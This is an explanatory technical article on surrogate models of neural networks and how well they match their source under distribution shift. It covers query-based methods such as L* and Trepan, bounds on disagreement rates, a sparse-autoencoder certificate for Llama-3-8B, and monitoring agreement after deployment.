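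Every counterexample is a real disagreement, because the method checks it against the network. Each state in the final automaton therefore reflects a difference in the network's behaviour on actual words. However, Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the rough automaton and the one L* proposes doesn't guarantee a match with the network. Suppose the invented network also rejects any word with 15 b's in a row. If the rough automaton puts the network's state after one b in the same region as its starting state, the search won't try a second b. The two automata would agree, and the search would stop without finding the exception. For some networks, the process also runs for a long time and produces more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size and keep the last automaton that L* proposed.

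Weiss and colleagues applied the method to networks that were 100% accurate on both training and test data for simple languages. Some had still failed to learn the intended language, and the search constructed words that they misclassified. Long counterexamples tended to make the automaton grow without improving it much, so the method always returns the shortest one available, and finding an error didn't require an unusually long input.

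These errors by the source networks matter for surrogates too. An automaton for the intended language would have had 100% fidelity to such a network on the test set but disagreed with it on the constructed words. Li and colleagues' bracket networks had the same problem, but the researchers had to think of the revealing strings themselves, whereas here the search found them. This is the clearest evidence that queries can supply information that a test set lacks, although a list of counterexamples doesn't show how often the automaton and network would disagree in any particular population.

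For some models, an exact conversion makes the search for inputs unnecessary. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert a random forest or a boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. Such a tree has perfect fidelity on every distribution. However, deciding whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. The result also doesn't cover neural networks, and the smallest equivalent tree may still be too large to read.

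### Choosing where to draw inputs

The source of the new inputs determines which shifts they can prepare a surrogate for. The table compares four sources against the shifts described at the start: familiar cases becoming more or less common, changed correlations, rare groups becoming common, and inputs outside the support of P.

| Source of new inputs | Example | Shifts it covers | Shifts it can miss |
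|---|---|---|---|
| A density fitted to the data | Gaussian mixture, Bastani and colleagues | Familiar cases changing in frequency, and rare groups that the density represents | Strongly changed correlations, and values beyond the data |
| Each feature's distribution separately | Trepan | Changed correlations, including new combinations of familiar values | Values beyond the data, and values that are rare for a single feature |
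| Uniform over a box | Craven's comparison | Rare groups, changed correlations, and extrapolation as far as the edge of the box | Anything beyond the box |
| Unlabelled records from the target population | ShapShift | Whatever has changed in that population | Shifts to any other population |

"Covers" here means only that the sample will contain such inputs. The surrogate still has to be able to match the network on them.

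In the two-feature example, where the network tests x₂ and the features are identical in the fitting data, Trepan would remove the ambiguity immediately because it draws each feature separately. About half of the constructed inputs would have features of opposite sign, and the split "x₁ ≥ 0" would be wrong on all of them. A mixture with a single group would do the same, because the method assumes independence within each group. A mixture with many narrow groups spaced along the line x₁ = x₂ would follow the data more closely. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 overall and 0.1 within each group, only about 4.5% of its draws have features of opposite sign, but 45 in every 1,000 is still enough to identify the right split. Narrower groups describe the data better but give less information about which feature the network uses.

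Rare groups are hard to capture with active sampling. Both tree methods can draw any number of inputs at a node, but only after earlier splits have created it. If a group makes up 0.1% of the sampling distribution, the first 1,000 inputs will contain about one member, so an early split is unlikely to isolate the group. The tree reaches it only if splits made for other reasons lead there. For example, if one of those splits is "age > 80" and the group makes up a tenth of patients over 80, the next 1,000 inputs drawn from those patients will contain about 100 members.

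Uniform sampling also gives these groups more weight if they occupy a large part of the box. But when Craven used it on the telephone task, Trepan refined the tree in regions with hardly any real cases. He chose to draw samples that follow the data's distribution because, in many domains, no concise tree can match the network everywhere.

If records from the second hospital are available, the analyst can use them as queries instead of synthesizing new ones. Craven suggested this for fields with plenty of unlabelled data, such as DNA sequences and robot sensor readings. *ShapShift* does this with records from both populations. A tree fitted this way is meant for one particular hospital, so the doctor at a third hospital would need records from her own hospital.

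New labels won't help if the surrogate can't represent the pattern in them. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate had low fidelity among the poorest blocks, which he attributes to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour there. If he is right, querying the network on more low-income blocks and refitting one line to the whole range would leave much of the mismatch, because the line would have to compromise between regions. A tree could split on income and fit each region separately.

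### Recent methods and tests on a separate shift

Recent work on copying models uses the same approach, usually without requiring a readable copy. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) records each synthetic input's signed distance from the source's decision boundary instead of its label alone. The sign shows which side of the boundary the input is on, and the size shows how far away it is. Distances therefore distinguish an input just inside the boundary from one deep inside it, even though both have the same label. With small and medium numbers of synthetic inputs, copies trained on distances generally matched the source better than copies trained on labels, and were more accurate on test data.

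Versions of the method that smooth the copy often increased its accuracy but reduced its fidelity to the source. Neural-network copies made fewer errors on the task but disagreed more with the source, and gradient-boosted copies lost a great deal of fidelity. An analyst who chose a query method by the copy's accuracy could therefore get a surrogate that is a worse guide to its source.

*RECAST* reconstructs a model from only 100 or 150 queries using counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the queried ones that receive a different label. With logistic regressions as sources, it had higher fidelity than two competing methods on income and reoffending data with both numbers of queries. It also measures fidelity under a real shift by training on Californian census records from 2018 and testing on Michigan records from 2014, which is a more demanding test than a held-out sample from California.

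Three query-based studies measure fidelity on a population that did not guide the sampling: *RECAST*, Craven's elevator experiment, and Lakkaraju and colleagues' tests of ROPE, which queries the network on shifted inputs. Of these, only *RECAST* is from 2025 or 2026, though there may be other studies from those years.

Neither Craven nor Lakkaraju and colleagues isolate the effect of queries under a shift. Craven ran no comparison without constructed inputs, and ROPE differs from its competitors in other ways too. A direct test would fit the same kind of tree to the same network with and without constructed inputs, then measure both trees on a second population. Repeating this for each row of the table above would show whether the choice of sampling distribution matters as much under a shift as it did in Craven's tests on familiar data. No such experiment appears to have been published, so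 the evidence that queries narrow a fidelity gap on real populations is still indirect.

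## Limits of wider sampling, and checking agreement on new inputs

An analyst can query the source network on any input, but more queries will not close every fidelity gap. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, a small surrogate can capture only part of what the queries reveal, and many constructed inputs describe people who could not exist. Someone still has to compare the two models on the inputs that arrive in deployment.

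### Covering pairs of features but not whole records

Suppose a patient record has 20 features and the analyst divides each into ten bins. That makes 10²⁰ cells, so a million queries can reach at most one cell in 100 trillion. If the analyst picks each query's bins at random, the query closest to a given patient will typically fall in the same bin as hers on only ten or eleven of the 20 features.

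Pairs of features are much easier to cover. The 190 pairs have 100 cells each, or 19,000 in total, and every query lands in 190 of them. About 1,300 random queries give a 95% chance of reaching every cell, and a million queries put about 10,000 in each.

This suits an additive model with pairwise terms. If it stores one value per cell, it has 15,571 free parameters: one constant, nine for each feature and 81 for each pair. If the network is also a sum of such terms, 15,571 well-chosen queries determine the surrogate in all 10²⁰ cells, including the ones no query reached.

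Wider sampling can fail to correct a pairwise surrogate when the network combines more than two features. Suppose the network outputs 1 when five particular features are all in their top bins, and 0 otherwise. Under uniform sampling, this happens for one input in 100,000. The best pairwise surrogate predicts about 0.009 for those inputs, and more queries only bring the fitted surrogate's prediction closer to that value. If the analyst rounds predictions to 0 or 1, the surrogate matches the network on 99.999% of uniform inputs but is wrong for every patient with the combination, and such patients may be common at a specialist clinic.

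Ferrere and colleagues found that single-feature and pairwise pieces usually capture most of a model's variance, but a combination this rare barely affects the variance under uniform sampling. A million random inputs will still include about ten with the combination, so the analyst can find the problem by listing the inputs on which the two models disagree, even though the surrogate cannot represent the combination.

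### Spreading eight leaves over a wider range

The eight-leaf tree fitted earlier on [0, 4] was off by 3.125 at x = 10. Refitting it on [0, 16] makes each leaf two units wide, with predictions of 1, 2.5, 3.5 and so on up to 8.5. At x = 10, where two leaves meet, the tree now predicts 5.5 or 6.5 and the network gives 6, so the error is 0.5. But the wider leaves fit the original range less closely. The table includes a compromise with four leaves on each side of x = 4.

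| Placement of the eight leaves | Typical error on [0, 4] | Typical error on [4, 16] | Error at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on [0, 4] | 0.11 | 3.57 | 3.125 |
| Four on [0, 4], four on [4, 16] | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Equal widths over [0, 16] | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

("Typical error" is the root-mean-square error.)

Refitting the tree on [0, 16] lowers its R² on [0, 4] from 0.98 to 0.73. The fidelity score on the fitting data doesn't show this drop. The refitted tree's R² on [0, 16] is also 0.98, because the network's output varies more over the wider range, which offsets the tree's larger errors.

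If a tree predicts a constant value in each leaf, the error within a leaf is proportional to the leaf's width wherever the network has a constant slope. Covering four times the range with the same error therefore takes about four times as many leaves. If three features matter and the analyst widens the range of each fourfold, the tree must have about 64 times as many leaves, and few people could read a tree that large.

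An analyst who has inputs from both P and Q can control the trade by choosing what share α of the fitting data comes from Q. The surrogate then minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)L_P + \alpha L_Q$$

Neither term can exceed the total, so L_P is at most L_mix/(1 − α) and L_Q is at most L_mix/α. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on 2% of the mixture. With α = 0.1, it disagrees on at most 2.2% of P and 20% of Q. With α = 0.5, it disagrees on at most 4% of each, but a small surrogate may no longer achieve 2% on this harder mixture.

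The earlier tree with two linear leaves avoids this trade-off because it represents this network exactly. For most networks, no readable surrogate is exact, so the analyst has to decide which inputs matter most.

### Inputs that describe nobody

An algorithm that draws each feature separately, as Trepan mostly does, will produce some unrealistic combinations, such as pregnant men in patient data. Hooker and Mentch use this example to criticise permutation importance, a common method that shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the model predicts. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

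Hooker and Mentch tested the method on simulated data with ten features whose importance they knew. Five of them, x₁ to x₅, had equal weight. When the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks appeared to rely on these two more than on the other three, and often more than on a feature with a larger weight. The linear models still gave the correct ranking.

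Many of the shuffled records lie in regions without data, where the models have to extrapolate. In a simpler simulation with two correlated features, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks and found that their predictions varied much more from one network to another in those regions than near the data.

These results need some care when applied to surrogates, because Hooker and Mentch compared the models with the true relation, while a surrogate only has to match its network. The network gives some output even for a pregnant man, and a tree that reproduces this output is faithful. But retraining the network could change that output, and a leaf used to describe it can't be used to describe real patients.

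Impossible inputs can still be useful for finding out which features a network uses. In the two-feature example, the single input x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1 eliminated three wrong rules, even though the two features were always equal in the data. Hooker and Mentch recommend, as one alternative, drawing a feature's new value from its distribution given the other features. This avoids impossible inputs such as pregnant men, but in the two-feature example it would always return the original value and eliminate none of the wrong rules.

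Some explanation methods create unfamiliar inputs during their search. A graph network classifies graphs, such as molecules, in which atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. To explain a prediction, many methods give each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then look for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. But the network was trained on graphs in which each edge was either present or absent.

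Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect on artificial graphs that contain either a house shape or a ring. The network was accurate only when all the edge weights were close to 1. In one example, they gave the shape's edges a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, and the network misclassified a graph it had classified correctly before. Those weights emphasise exactly the edges that determine the class, as a good explanation should.

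Chen and colleagues' surrogate is a second graph network that is no easier to interpret than the original. They train it on the original graphs and on reweighted copies, then apply the explanation method to it instead of to the original network. They prove that the two networks share an explanation if both are nearly as accurate as possible and the task has a single, stable explanation. But the reweighted copies carry the true labels, so training pushes the second network toward the correct answer even on graphs the original gets wrong. An explanation of the second network may therefore not account for the original's mistakes.

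### Counting disagreements on new inputs

The simplest check is to run both models on inputs from the new population and count how often they disagree, which needs no true labels. If the true rate of disagreement is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If a surrogate and its source network agree on all 299 sampled inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that their disagreement rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of inputs checked without a disagreement. Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 inputs. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

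Even a good surrogate will often fail a test that allows no disagreements. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that if the true rate is 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, the chance of seeing no events in 299 trials is about 22%. Most of the surrogates described so far disagree with their networks far more often than that, so estimating the disagreement rate is more useful than requiring zero disagreements. If 15 of 300 inputs produce a disagreement, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

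The inputs must be independent of one another and of the surrogate's fitting. Ten readings from each of 30 patients provide weaker evidence than one reading from each of 300, because an error on one reading is likely to recur in the same patient's other readings. An analyst who uses the disagreements to repair the surrogate needs new inputs to test the repaired version. Testing many candidates on the same inputs also weakens the result. If 20 surrogates each have a true disagreement rate of 1% and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will match the network on all 300 inputs.

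Running the models usually takes less effort than collecting the inputs. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day needs six days to collect 300, and its doctors may rely on the surrogate in the meantime. The check can therefore detect divergence only after it has occurred. A good result at the second hospital applies only to patients like those in its sample, so it doesn't guarantee agreement at a third hospital, or at the second after its patients change.

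The overall disagreement rate can also be low even when the surrogate and the network disagree often in one region. If the surrogate is a tree, the analyst can check each leaf separately, but bounding disagreement at 1% in each of eight leaves takes about 300 inputs per leaf, or 2,400 in total. If few patients reach one of the leaves, collecting its 300 inputs may take months.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

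For replacement models, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a more formal guarantee. They replace the activations at one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and run the later layers unchanged. They also record which features are active on a calibration sample and build a version of the replacement model that uses only those features. Their bound is

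$$R(f) \le R(g_G) + \varepsilon + B\eta$$

Here R(f) is the original network's average loss, and R(g_G), the proxy risk, is the loss of the restricted replacement model. The reconstruction gap, ε, is the average absolute difference in loss between the original network and the unrestricted replacement model. The unseen-feature rate, η, is the share of new inputs that need a feature missing from the calibration sample, and B is the largest possible difference in loss.

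For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the terms were 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits per token. Adding 0.75 for sampling error with 10,000 sequences gives a certificate of about 7.92 bits. The network's measured loss was 5.29 bits, so the bound held. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

That standard is too lenient to establish high fidelity. At layer 30, the replacement model's top prediction matched the network's only 67% of the time. Layer 20 also received an informative certificate, of 12.6 bits, although the top predictions matched only 36% of the time. Agreement might have been higher if the tests had kept this autoencoder's usual 192 active features instead of 64. Either way, the bound limits the network's loss and doesn't measure agreement. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge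 that measuring the network's loss directly gives a tighter bound. They use the certificate to test whether the reconstruction preserves enough information to support any bound.

The guarantee also assumes that the evaluation text and future text come from the same distribution. Every term in the bound is an average over that distribution, and the correction for sampling error requires independent samples from it. If the text changes, all three terms on the right can grow, and the theorem does not limit how much.

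Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested two kinds of corrupted text, one with 15% of its tokens replaced at random and one made entirely of random tokens. They kept the original pool of features but remeasured the other quantities on 70,000 samples of each kind. The certificate remained informative with 15% replacement but became uninformative with random tokens. Each certificate applies to only one distribution, so the result on ordinary English didn't guarantee either of the others. The failure on random text is little evidence about the autoencoder, because even a perfect reconstruction would fail. No model can have an average loss below 16.97 bits when every token is equally likely.

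The unseen-feature rate may be of limited use as an alarm for unfamiliar text, although computing it requires neither true labels nor the network's later layers. The calibration sample for Llama-3-8B activated 130,700 of the 131,072 features at layer 30, leaving only 372 that could trigger the alarm. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tried counting a feature as seen only if it appeared at least five times in the calibration sample. This would make the alarm more sensitive but also more prone to false alarms, because the share of familiar inputs with an unseen feature rose from 0.3% to 5.5%.

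### Disagreement as a test for shift

Sometimes an analyst has new inputs but can't run the source network on them. Rosenfeld and Garg define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their rate of disagreement under the new distribution minus their rate under the old one:

$$\Delta(g,h) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[g(x) \ne h(x)\big] - \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[g(x) \ne h(x)\big]$$

If g is a surrogate and h is its source network, the discrepancy between them is the fidelity gap. If the network is unavailable, the analyst can replace it with a critic trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible, as in the error bounds described earlier. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that error under shift cannot be bounded without some assumption.

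Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use the same idea to test whether a shift is likely to harm a deployed model. They train new classifiers of the same type to fit the training data but disagree with the model on a small sample of new inputs. With m new inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so all of them together count for less than one correct answer on the training data. They repeat this with a fresh sample from the original distribution. If the classifiers disagree with the model on many more of the new inputs than of the original-distribution sample, the test flags the shift. The test outperformed earlier ones, particularly with samples as small as ten inputs.

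An analyst could apply this test to a surrogate by training critics from the surrogate's own family. In the two-feature example, a critic that tests x₂ agrees with the surrogate on all the fitting data but disagrees once the features become independent, so the test would detect the missing information. But the test would miss the problem with the line fitted to x² on [0, 1]. No other line matches that one on [0, 1], so no critic could disagree with it at x = 3, where it is far below the network. More flexible critics could disagree there, but they could also disagree on many harmless shifts.

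Training a critic requires a loss that rewards disagreement. Marchant and colleagues proved in 2025 that such losses, which they call inconsistent, can miss the largest disagreement. Their proof applies to both of these methods, but only when there are more than two classes.

Suppose there are five classes and an input is 0.8 times as common under P as under Q. The critic should disagree with the surrogate there, because disagreeing gains more under Q than it loses under P. But the loss that Ginsberg and colleagues use rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over the other four labels. If the loss weights its agreement and disagreement terms equally, it is lowest when the critic gives 44% to the surrogate's label and about 14% to each of the others. The surrogate's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with the surrogate.

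Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability on the surrogate's label, and prove that it is consistent. They tried it on heart-disease data with five levels of severity, scoring each version of the test by how often it ranks a shifted sample above an unshifted one. With ten new patients, the new loss raised this score from 0.82 to 0.91. With 50, both versions were almost perfect. The losses are equivalent when there are two classes, so the problem doesn't affect a surrogate that labels patients as high or low risk. It could matter for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

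### Monitoring after deployment

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) adapts the disagreement approach to continuous monitoring and doesn't need the training data once the model is in use. Its tests used synthetic, image and healthcare datasets, and its detection rates varied between runs. The method monitors a model's own performance, so using it to monitor a surrogate's fidelity would extend the method.

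A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no report of anyone monitoring a surrogate's agreement with its network in real use. Hospitals and companies may run such checks without publishing them, but *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* says that organisations rarely monitor the fidelity of explanations as carefully as predictive performance.

That study also shows why a surrogate can become outdated after its source changes. It retrained a fraud detector on data from later periods and compared the old detector's explanations with those from the retrained one. It scored each explanation by replacing the five highest-ranked features with typical values and measuring how much the retrained detector's output changed. The old explanations still identified features that mattered, but they were less faithful than the new ones by about the same amount in each period. The detector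 was not a neural network, and the explanations covered single transactions. Still, retraining can change any source model's outputs on familiar inputs, so an analyst needs to repeat the agreement check each time the owner retrains the network.
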